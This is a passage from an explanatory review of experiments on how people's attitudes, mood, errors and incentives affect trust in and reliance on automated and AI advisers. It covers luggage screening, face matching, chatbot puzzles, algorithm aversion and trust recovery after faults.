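Merritt also found that neither the system's perceived accuracy nor people's view of their own accuracy had a significant direct effect on reliance at any time. The system's perceived accuracy may still affect reliance indirectly, by leading people to trust the system more and therefore use it more.

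The shift from liking to trust is also less certain than the effect of mood, because Merritt manipulated mood but only measured liking and trust. These two attitudes overlap so much that small differences in the data can determine which one reaches statistical significance, so a significant result for liking and a non-significant one for trust do not establish that liking mattered more.

Merritt suggested that designers could encourage appropriate reliance early on by making people like a new system, since a good mood is easy to induce. This might reduce disuse of a good system, but it would presumably increase over-reliance on a poor one, because a good mood doesn't help people tell which recommendations are wrong.

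A more recent experiment, reported in Shirase's (2026) dissertation *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, which Merritt supervised, did not find the effect of mood. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear before people used an X-ray screening aid. This worked for some of the emotions, but they had no significant relation to trust in the aid or reliance on it.

The two experiments may not conflict outright. Shirase studied particular emotions, whereas Merritt contrasted good and bad moods, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. Still, Shirase's result makes it risky to treat mood as a dependable way to change reliance. Propensity to trust machines did strongly predict initial trust, as it had in the earlier luggage studies. A stable tendency to trust may matter more than a person's current mood.

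Liking had a narrower effect when people could turn to another adviser. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), people screening X-ray images received advice at the same time from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either adviser, so disuse in this experiment was not specifically a rejection of machines. Someone who ignores an automated aid may also ignore a human colleague, perhaps because they prefer to decide for themselves.

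Among participants who took advice, those who liked the automation more than the human increasingly favoured it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust significantly predicted which adviser people relied on. The early result matches Merritt's 2011 experiment, but the later one does not, because trust did not replace liking as the predictor of reliance. Merritt and colleagues suggested that people may rely on advice differently when they have two advisers. Too few people may also have taken advice for the experiment to detect a modest effect. The researchers measured liking and trust here but did not manipulate them, so even the early result does not establish that liking caused reliance.

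### Studies in which a link is missing

The luggage experiments mostly support the view that general attitudes are weakly linked to trust and that trust is more strongly linked to use. Two medical studies fit this account less easily.

In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) used a screening task with medical images and gave people questionnaires about characteristics including their personality, willingness to take risks, desire for control and confidence in their own abilities. These characteristics predicted how much trust people reported but did not significantly predict whether people used the automation.

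Part of the explanation may be how Hass measured trust. The measures included a propensity-to-trust questionnaire and the trust items from the 1993 complacency scale, both of which concern machines in general. When personality questionnaires predict scores on such measures, they are predicting other self-reports, which does not show that they would predict a decision about a particular image.

In follow-up analyses, Hass did find a less direct relation between trust before the task and later use, which people's confidence in the automation and their desire for mastery helped explain. This fits Lee and See's view that trust is only one of several influences on whether people rely on automation. However, Hass measured these attitudes and did not assign them, so the analysis assumes that trust affects confidence and desire for mastery, which then affect use.

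The other study, *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* (Bauermann, Rotthoff and colleagues, 2025), found little sign of even the first link. In it, 82 German medical students watched a four-minute video of a student reassuring a patient about a tick bite, and had to imagine that they were that student. An avatar then gave them feedback on "their" performance, such as how often they had made eye contact, followed by recommendations for next time.

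The researchers told participants that AI had produced all the comments. In fact, software had measured the student's gaze and facial expressions, and a doctor had turned the measurements into comments. Participants rated how trustworthy they found the feedback and whether they would change their behaviour because of it. At the end, they completed a 12-item questionnaire about AI in general, with statements such as "AI will make this world a better place".

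General attitude toward AI correlated .09 with the perceived trustworthiness of the feedback and .13 with that of the recommendations, and neither correlation was significant. But the study had 82 participants, so this result doesn't rule out a link. The 95% interval for the .09 correlation runs from about -.13 to .30, which includes the .23 that Drzakowski found between general trust in machines and initial trust in the detector.

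Bauermann and colleagues found that people with a better attitude toward AI were more willing to change their behaviour in response to the feedback (a correlation of .26), but found almost no relation for the recommendations (.05). Only one of the four correlations they tested between attitude and these ratings was significant, so it could easily be a chance result. It also concerns what people said they would do after feedback on somebody else's performance.

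Trust in the feedback was much more closely related to how trustworthy participants found the avatar's delivery (a correlation of .63), though the two questions are very similar, which probably inflates the figure. Even so, these students had just watched the video and heard the comments, so they could judge whether remarks about eye contact were plausible and had less need to rely on their opinion of AI in general.

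### When prior attitudes matter most

Together, the experiments suggest, as Lee and See expected, that prior attitudes matter most before people have much evidence about a particular system. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* and similarly separated dispositional trust, which comes from the person, from situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from what the person knows about the system. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, likewise describe trust in a new technology as vague and changeable at first and more stable later.

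A prior attitude should fade as people observe a system's decisions. Suppose an optimist expects the system to be right 90% of the time and a sceptic expects 60%. Each gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed decisions, and the system is actually right 80% of the time.

| Decisions observed | Optimist's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
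| 10, of which 8 are right | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 90, of which 72 are right | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

After ten decisions, the optimist has 9 expected successes and 8 observed ones, or 17 out of 20 (85%). The sceptic has 6 and 8, or 14 out of 20 (70%). By 90 decisions, their initial expectations hardly matter. The calculation reproduces the main result of the luggage experiments, although real people do not update this neatly and trust involves feelings as well as estimates.

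It also fits the 2013 experiment. If people can't tell whether a recommendation was right, they can't count it for or against the system, so optimists and sceptics continue to view the system very differently. Prior attitudes should therefore last longer when a system's errors are hard to spot, as with one that summarises long documents, than when they quickly become obvious.

The evidence that the effect of attitudes fades over time is stronger for trust than for behaviour. Drzakowski found that general trust in machines was more closely related to monitoring in the second half of her task than in the first. Shirase's result on propensity concerns initial trust, not later reliance. Most of this work comes from a small group of connected researchers who used the same kind of task, often with students and in a single session.

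A more basic limitation is that none of these researchers randomly assigned a general attitude toward automation. Merritt and Shirase manipulated people's feelings, and Drzakowski manipulated the quality of the machine, but all of them measured people's existing propensity to trust machines. People who trust machines may also be more experienced with them or better at using them, and either could affect reliance. To test the effect of attitude itself, researchers would have to change some people's general view of automation, keep the machine the same for everyone, and observe how people use it.

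The calculation assumes that both people see the same evidence, but a prior attitude can affect what evidence they see and so have lasting effects through the loop that Lee and See described. If the sceptic is right 70% of the time when working alone and expects the system to be right only 60% of the time, they won't use it, and their estimate will stay at 60%. If the optimist uses the system and counts every unchecked answer as correct, their estimate will rise from 90% instead of falling to 80%.

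## Experiments on favourable attitudes and the acceptance of wrong advice

Early experiments on complacency showed that people can miss a system's mistakes without having an especially high opinion of it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed.

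For some participants the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one, although some of them had a routine that was always poor. When people had no other tasks, they monitored both kinds of routine well. The researchers therefore produced poor monitoring by changing the routine and the workload, without changing anyone's attitude.

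Later researchers tested whether attitudes also matter by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and comparing those who viewed AI favourably with those who did not.

### Unreliable guidance about faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with a "prediction", which the researchers told some participants came from AI and told the others came from humans. The researchers had invented all the predictions and made exactly half of them correct, so people would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Participants earned £5 however well they did.

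On average, people followed 48.4 of the 80 predictions when they thought AI had made them and 46.9 when they thought humans had, but the difference was not significant. Someone who ignored the predictions would agree with about 40 by chance, so the predictions had some influence, but attributing them to AI added little. Overall accuracy was 66%, close to the 67% that people achieved without guidance in an earlier study.

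In an experiment on matching pairs of faces, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found that labels reading "same" or "different" shifted people's judgments equally whether the labels came from a human or a computer. Participants nonetheless said they distrusted human identification more.

Participants' reports of their own reliance also did not match their behaviour well. In the study by Pearson and colleagues, those who said they had always used the guidance followed only 49.7 of the 80 predictions, while those who said they had not used it followed 43.5. The first group classified 62% of the faces correctly and the second group 70%.

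### Separating discrimination from readiness to follow

Pearson and colleagues used signal detection theory to relate attitudes to performance. This method separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one particular answer. For example, a doctor who reports a tumour on every scan will find every tumour but has not distinguished healthy patients from sick ones.

The method starts with two rates. In the doctor's case, the hit rate is the share of tumours that the doctor reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans on which the doctor reports a tumour. The two measures are then:

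- d′ ("d prime") = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two things apart, and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect. A negative c means the person is inclined to say "yes", and a positive c means they are inclined to say "no".

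To calculate d′ and c, Pearson and colleagues defined a hit as classifying a face correctly when the guidance was right, and a false alarm as classifying it incorrectly when the guidance was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants followed the guidance in both cases. So d′ measures how well they told right guidance from wrong, and c measures how ready they were to follow it. However, Pearson and colleagues interpret d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and c as a tendency to answer "real" or "synthetic".

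Readers can check this from the averages. People followed 30.3 of the 40 right predictions (76%) and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones (43%). The corresponding z values, 0.70 and −0.17, give a d′ of about 0.87 and a c of about −0.26. Pearson and colleagues report 0.90 and −0.28, and small differences are normal when researchers calculate the measures for each person before averaging. The calculation does not use how often people answered "real", so c cannot measure a tendency to give that answer.

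Someone good at recognising synthetic faces would have a high d′ even if they ignored the guidance, because they would agree with more right predictions than wrong ones.

After the task, participants completed the GAAIS, the questionnaire about general attitudes to AI. Those who were less worried about AI had a lower d′. Each additional point on the five-point negative subscale, where a higher score means less worry, was associated with a d′ 0.15 lower across all participants and 0.19 lower among those with AI guidance. The relation was not significant among those with human guidance. The positive subscale did not significantly predict d′ in either group, so the lower d′ was linked more to a lack of worry about AI than to enthusiasm for it.

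Neither subscale significantly predicted c, so although unworried people were worse at telling right guidance from wrong, there is no sign that they followed more guidance overall. The difference in d′ was also small. If an average participant's d′ fell by 0.15 and c stayed the same, they would follow about one more wrong prediction and reject about one more right one, making about two extra mistakes in 80 faces.

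Trust in other people did predict c. Pearson and colleagues concluded that trusting people are more inclined to call a face real. If c measures readiness to follow guidance, a simpler explanation is that people who trust others are slightly more willing to take advice. This would also fit the finding that people who said they had not used the guidance had a higher c than those who said they always had.

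### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a stronger relation between trust and accepting wrong answers. They ran three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people in all, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

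Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as often as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the tempting wrong answer to randomly chosen puzzles and the correct answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it had the right answer, but only 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people chose not to consult it. When people did consult it, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

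Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It was more common among people who scored higher on three questions from Jian and colleagues' trust scale. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a faulty answer by 3.47, which would raise an 80% chance to about 93%. People who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more often.

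In the second experiment, which put some people under time pressure, more trusting people were again more likely to follow the chatbot's answers. Across all the experiments, they also showed a larger gap in accuracy between correct and faulty AI. This differs from the faces experiment, where a favourable attitude went with poorer discrimination but not with more following. Shaw and Nave's scale measured trust, which is closer to the decision to follow an answer than a general attitude is. Their participants also chose whether to consult the AI at all.

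### What incentives and feedback changed

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
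| Faulty AI answers followed, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Incentives and feedback led people to reject faulty answers about twice as often as before, without rejecting correct ones more often. But they still followed most of the faulty answers.

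People also solved many more puzzles on their own when they had incentives and feedback (last row of the table), so some of the improvement with faulty AI probably came from working harder. Compared with working alone, faulty AI reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary condition and about 19 points with incentives and feedback. People followed fewer wrong answers with incentives and feedback, but their loss of accuracy was no smaller.

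Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested payment alone in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, with the option of declining to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the AI nearly always got them wrong.

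In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined only 6% and 3% of the time. Across the later experiments, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. Access to AI also raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one reduced their reliance on AI only a little. They consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without these incentives, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. People without AI got 33% right under the same incentives.

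Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI, so the groups with and without it should have started with similar attitudes. The large difference between them came from having an answer available. Attitudes may affect how strongly a person responds to that answer, but people do not need an unusually favourable attitude to accept bad advice.

### Measuring attitudes after the task

Pearson and colleagues measured attitudes or trust after people had used the AI's advice, as did Shaw and Nave. As in Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment, people may therefore have trusted the AI more because they had missed its errors, rather than the other way round.

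The same explanation would also fit the results of the faces experiment. People who spotted the AI's bad predictions may have become more worried about AI, while those who had human guidance had no new evidence about AI. That would produce a relation between attitude and d′ in the AI group but not in the human group. Spotting bad predictions is less likely to change GAAIS scores by a large amount, because the scale asks about AI in general, but Pearson and colleagues found only a small relation.

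It is also unclear whether the relation differed between the two groups. Pearson and colleagues analysed each group separately and found a significant result in only one, which does not show that the groups differed. If the groups counted about equally towards the overall figure of −0.15, the figure for the human group would be roughly −0.11. That differs from the other group's −0.19 by less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.1.

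Skill at puzzles could also explain both trust and performance, because people who are good at puzzles may catch more of a chatbot's errors and may have learned from earlier experience to distrust it. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow faulty answers. But the correlations among the personal characteristics measured in the first experiment were all between −.19 and .18, so trust was not simply another measure of intelligence.

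The same problem of timing affects a study of who checks a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most of the 199 participants checked either all of the chatbot's answers or none of them, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visiting none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore more accurate on the questions it got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so trust was not significantly related to overall accuracy.

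Yazan and colleagues call this "prior" trust, and their questions were about using chatbots for information in general. But participants answered these questions after the task, and by then those who had checked the answers would have discovered some of the errors. People who had not checked had less reason to lower their trust.

Participants agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm and used emojis than when it was neutral. The researchers assigned the chatbot's manner at random, so this is better evidence of cause. However, warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on those questions, and a friendly manner may affect people in ways other than raising their trust.

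### Measuring trust or attitudes first

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust before the behaviour they wanted to predict. In their first experiment, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

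The researchers then compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was high, doctors changed their answers after 26% of wrong AI diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer, and of .50 to .78 between trust and over-reliance. The researchers grouped all the decisions by trust rating, from 0 to 10, and correlated the averages for each rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions, so these results can't be compared directly with the much lower correlations in the earlier experiments. If half of the wrong diagnoses had come at moments of high trust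 and half at other times, the doctors' rates of 26% and 8% would give a correlation of only about .24 across individual decisions.

Pooling everyone's decisions also mixes differences between people with changes in each person's trust over time. A rating of 9 might come from someone who always trusts the AI or from someone whose trust has just risen after good advice. The results are good evidence that trust in a system predicts what people do next, but they do not establish that a general attitude to AI has the same effect.

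In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason changed what people saw when their trust was high. Giving reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, and a forced ten-second pause also helped. Showing the reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, provide better evidence about general attitudes because they measured these attitudes a week before the task. They asked a sample of Americans six questions about AI and automation, then invited them to a seemingly unrelated job. The 2,784 people who took part reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports, and had to accept or correct each one.

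People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate, while those with favourable attitudes accepted more of its wrong suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. People had reported their attitudes a week before the task, so the experience of doing it cannot explain these results.

However, Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because they were more careful or more used to reading tables. The researchers randomly chose which participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and those participants accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

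Some differences between people may be stable but hard to detect with a questionnaire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment in which each person's rate of over-reliance stayed much the same throughout. Scores on personality questionnaires were only marginally related to this rate, and the researchers could not reliably identify over-reliant people in advance. They suggested that a system should instead adapt to how a person uses it.

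### When favourable beliefs help

In the faces and puzzle experiments, the AI was right only about half the time, so following it led to unusually many errors. Favourable beliefs can improve people's decisions when a system is more accurate than they are.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, studied this in a task where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. They first reanalysed data from 101 people whose accuracy had risen from 76% alone to 85% with a simulated face recognition system that was right 97.6% of the time. Those who said they would rather have a computer's help next time had improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who preferred a human's. People who thought the system was better than they were had also improved more than those who thought it was worse.

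These participants had answered the questions after the task, so they may have preferred the computer because it had helped them. In a second experiment, Carragher and colleagues asked 160 people about trust before and after they used a system that was right 95% of the time. People with higher trust in automation relative to their confidence in themselves again improved more.

Even the people who trusted the system did worse on average than the system would have done alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions or failed to fix its errors. A few participants reached 100% with its help, so rejecting some advice can be worthwhile for people who can recognise the errors.

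Following nearly all of a system's answers can help with one system and hurt with another, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task a trusting user follows 90% of a system's answers, whether they are right or wrong. A sceptical user follows 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which is close to the average in the faces experiment.

| System's accuracy | Trusting user's accuracy | Sceptical user's accuracy |
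|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 77% | 72% | 72% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

The sceptic is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but when the system is accurate, this matters less than how many right answers the sceptic rejects. An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time will therefore make trust look more harmful than it would be with a good system. Researchers need many errors to measure over-reliance precisely, but adding them also changes whether it is sensible to follow the advice.

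Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, came closer to testing whether a favourable belief causes over-reliance, because they varied the belief themselves. In their experiment, 94 students matched faces with the help of an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The students believed they were using three different algorithms, one described as 95% accurate, one as 70% accurate and one as having unknown accuracy, but all the predictions came from the same algorithm.

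When the prediction was right, describing the algorithm as 70% accurate instead of 95% reduced the odds of a correct decision by 17%. When the prediction was wrong, the lower figure raised those odds by about 44%. People's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two descriptions, since most of the predictions were right. A higher opinion of the algorithm made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. The study of chatbot users found the same pattern, but in this experiment the researchers had caused the difference in opinion.

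Each student saw only three or four wrong predictions under each description, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also changed what students believed about a particular algorithm's accuracy, and a general liking for AI may have a weaker effect.

Experience with a system can also change such beliefs. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann. People first completed a round in which every AI prediction was right, and they received feedback on their performance. They then relied on the AI more, and made more mistakes once it started making errors.

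## Experiments on how errors turn users against a system

Experiments support the usual account of disuse only under some conditions. In that account, a person notices an error, trusts the system less and then rejects it. People often fail to notice an error, though, and many who do notice one lose trust but keep using the system.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray traced the start of this sequence in a 1992 juice-plant experiment, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes. Participants could run two pumps and a heater by hand or leave any of them to an automatic controller. They ran the plant repeatedly over three days and rated their trust after each run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

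Trust did not return as soon as the pump worked again. According to Lee and See, trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault. A lasting fault keeps lowering trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters as much as its size. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, perhaps because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little. People will even rely on faulty automation if they learned about the fault beforehand.

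In two experiments with a similar plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Losing trust in one controller therefore does not necessarily turn an operator against automation in general. In a later experiment, however, participants who monitored two automated drones tended to trust or distrust them as a single system.

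Muir and Moray also thought that trust begins as faith in a machine and only later comes to depend on its record. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated their procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. If so, errors can damage trust from the start.

Whether operators who lose trust in automation stop using it depends on the alternative, which in these plants was manual control. Lee (1992) tracked both trust and self-confidence in four experiments for a dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust from 9 out of 10 to 6. An operator whose self-confidence is 8 would probably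 switch to manual control, while one whose self-confidence is 4 would probably leave the automation on.

Lee's equation for how much operators used the automation also included a personal bias for each operator. In the third experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation. This is unusually direct evidence that a general attitude affects reliance, because the equation also accounted for trust and self-confidence. The finding conflicts with the two null results that Parasuraman and Riley cited. Lee observed each operator over many runs, which may have given a steadier measure of behaviour. But Lee did not assign the attitudes, so operators who disliked automation may have differed in other ways.

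Distrust can also lead people to check a system instead of rejecting it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, and Muir and Moray found the same relation. When a system has only occasional faults, extra checking may be better than taking manual control.

### How much trust one error costs

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single errors. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested them 40 times on which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

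| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell by about 4 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by about 1.5 after a right one, so it took about three right recommendations to make up for one wrong one. At that rate, trust will rise if an aid is right more than about three-quarters of the time and fall if it is right less often. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

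Even a fair-minded person would react more strongly to an aid's errors than to its right answers. Suppose someone expects an aid to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed decisions. A right answer raises the estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while a wrong one lowers it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The error changes the estimate four times as much because this person expected errors to be rare.

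Another difference in the table is harder to justify. When people's first answer was right and the aid's recommendation was wrong, trust in the aid fell 5.0 points if they followed the recommendation but only 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. Another possible explanation is that people follow advice when they trust the aid more, and so have more trust to lose.

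In Yang and colleagues' experiment, propensity to trust machines did not significantly affect how much people's trust changed after right or wrong advice. But it did predict their trust after the 40th trial, when each extra point of propensity was associated with about 0.45 points more trust. People with a higher propensity apparently started with more trust and kept that lead. In Drzakowski's luggage-screening task, by contrast, general trust in machines was almost unrelated to trust in the detector after 20 minutes. Yang and colleagues' trials usually took only about nine minutes, which may have been too short for the initial difference to disappear.

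### When a system starts badly

Lee and See cite evidence that people trust and use a system less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improves.

In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49 and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds, so an automated aid's recommendation could be very useful. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid was improving did not trust it more even in the last block, when it made no errors.

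The researchers then gave 49 new people an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. The participants' trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

The experiment is weak evidence for that particular threshold. In the first block, the new group trusted its 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid, so its trust had more room to rise. The researchers also recruited the new group separately instead of assigning people to the two starting levels at random. Lee and See report estimates that trust drops quickly below 60%, 70% or 90% reliability, depending on the system.

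Participants never learned the correct answers, so they could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. Someone who sees the right colour 70% of the time will agree with an aid that performs at chance (50% accuracy) on half the images, and with a perfect aid on 70% of them. The improvement from chance to perfect accuracy will therefore look modest to that person.

### Expecting a machine to be perfect

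*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three studies in which Dzindolet and colleagues again used the task of spotting a camouflaged soldier. Students at first considered the automated detector trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector. When students learned why the detector might err, they trusted it and relied on it more, whether or not it deserved their trust.

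An explanation may help by making errors seem less arbitrary, more like the constant fault in a pump. It would be more useful if it also helped people recognise which answers are likely to be wrong, for instance by warning that the detector mistakes certain shadows for people.

Merritt's team linked one part of the perfect automation schema, all-or-none thinking, to loss of trust. This kind of thinking may explain why a single error can matter so much.

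A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two people both expect an aid to be right 95% of the time. The first thinks accuracy varies by degrees from aid to aid, and holds the 95% estimate as firmly as if they had seen the aid get 19 of 20 decisions right. After one error, this person's estimate falls to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the aid works and a 10% chance that it is broken. A working aid never errs, and a broken one is right half the time. After one error, this person is certain that the aid is broken, so the estimate falls to 50%. Later correct answers will not raise it, because a working aid would never have made the error.

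Few people think in such extreme terms, but the example shows why two people who start with the same trust can react very differently to one mistake.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compared reactions to machines and humans to find out whether people judge machines more harshly. They ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

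Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one experiment someone else's. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the forecasts and accuracy of the model, the human, both or neither before choosing.

The model predicted more accurately than people in every experiment. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predicting students' success and 90% to 97% larger in ranking states. Yet in all four experiments, people were less likely to choose the model if they had seen its forecasts. Those who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of these 741 people saw it do better.

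Loss of confidence may explain why people turned against the model. Seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, whereas seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

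However, the model's advantage was not always easy to see. In the first experiment, people earned $1 for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentile points of a student's actual standing. The model's forecasts were that close only about 18% of the time and the participants' own 14%, so people would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. People mostly saw the model miss, and about a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts happened to outperform it.

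Aversion was weaker in the airline task, where the model's advantage was much clearer. When people who saw both forecasters are compared with people who had not seen the model perform, the test results convert to correlations of about .38 in the first experiment but only .12 and .15 in the airline experiments. The task may not be the only reason for the difference, because the airline participants were online workers and the others came to a laboratory.

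Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other participants.

Logg and colleagues measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

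- weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

If someone estimates 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises their estimate to 153, they have moved halfway to the advice and given it a weight of 50%. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 45% and the same advice from other people a weight of 30%. Other researchers, when asked to predict the result of a similar experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

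The two sets of results differ partly because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than the human when they had seen neither perform. People can start out preferring an algorithm and then turn against it after seeing its errors.

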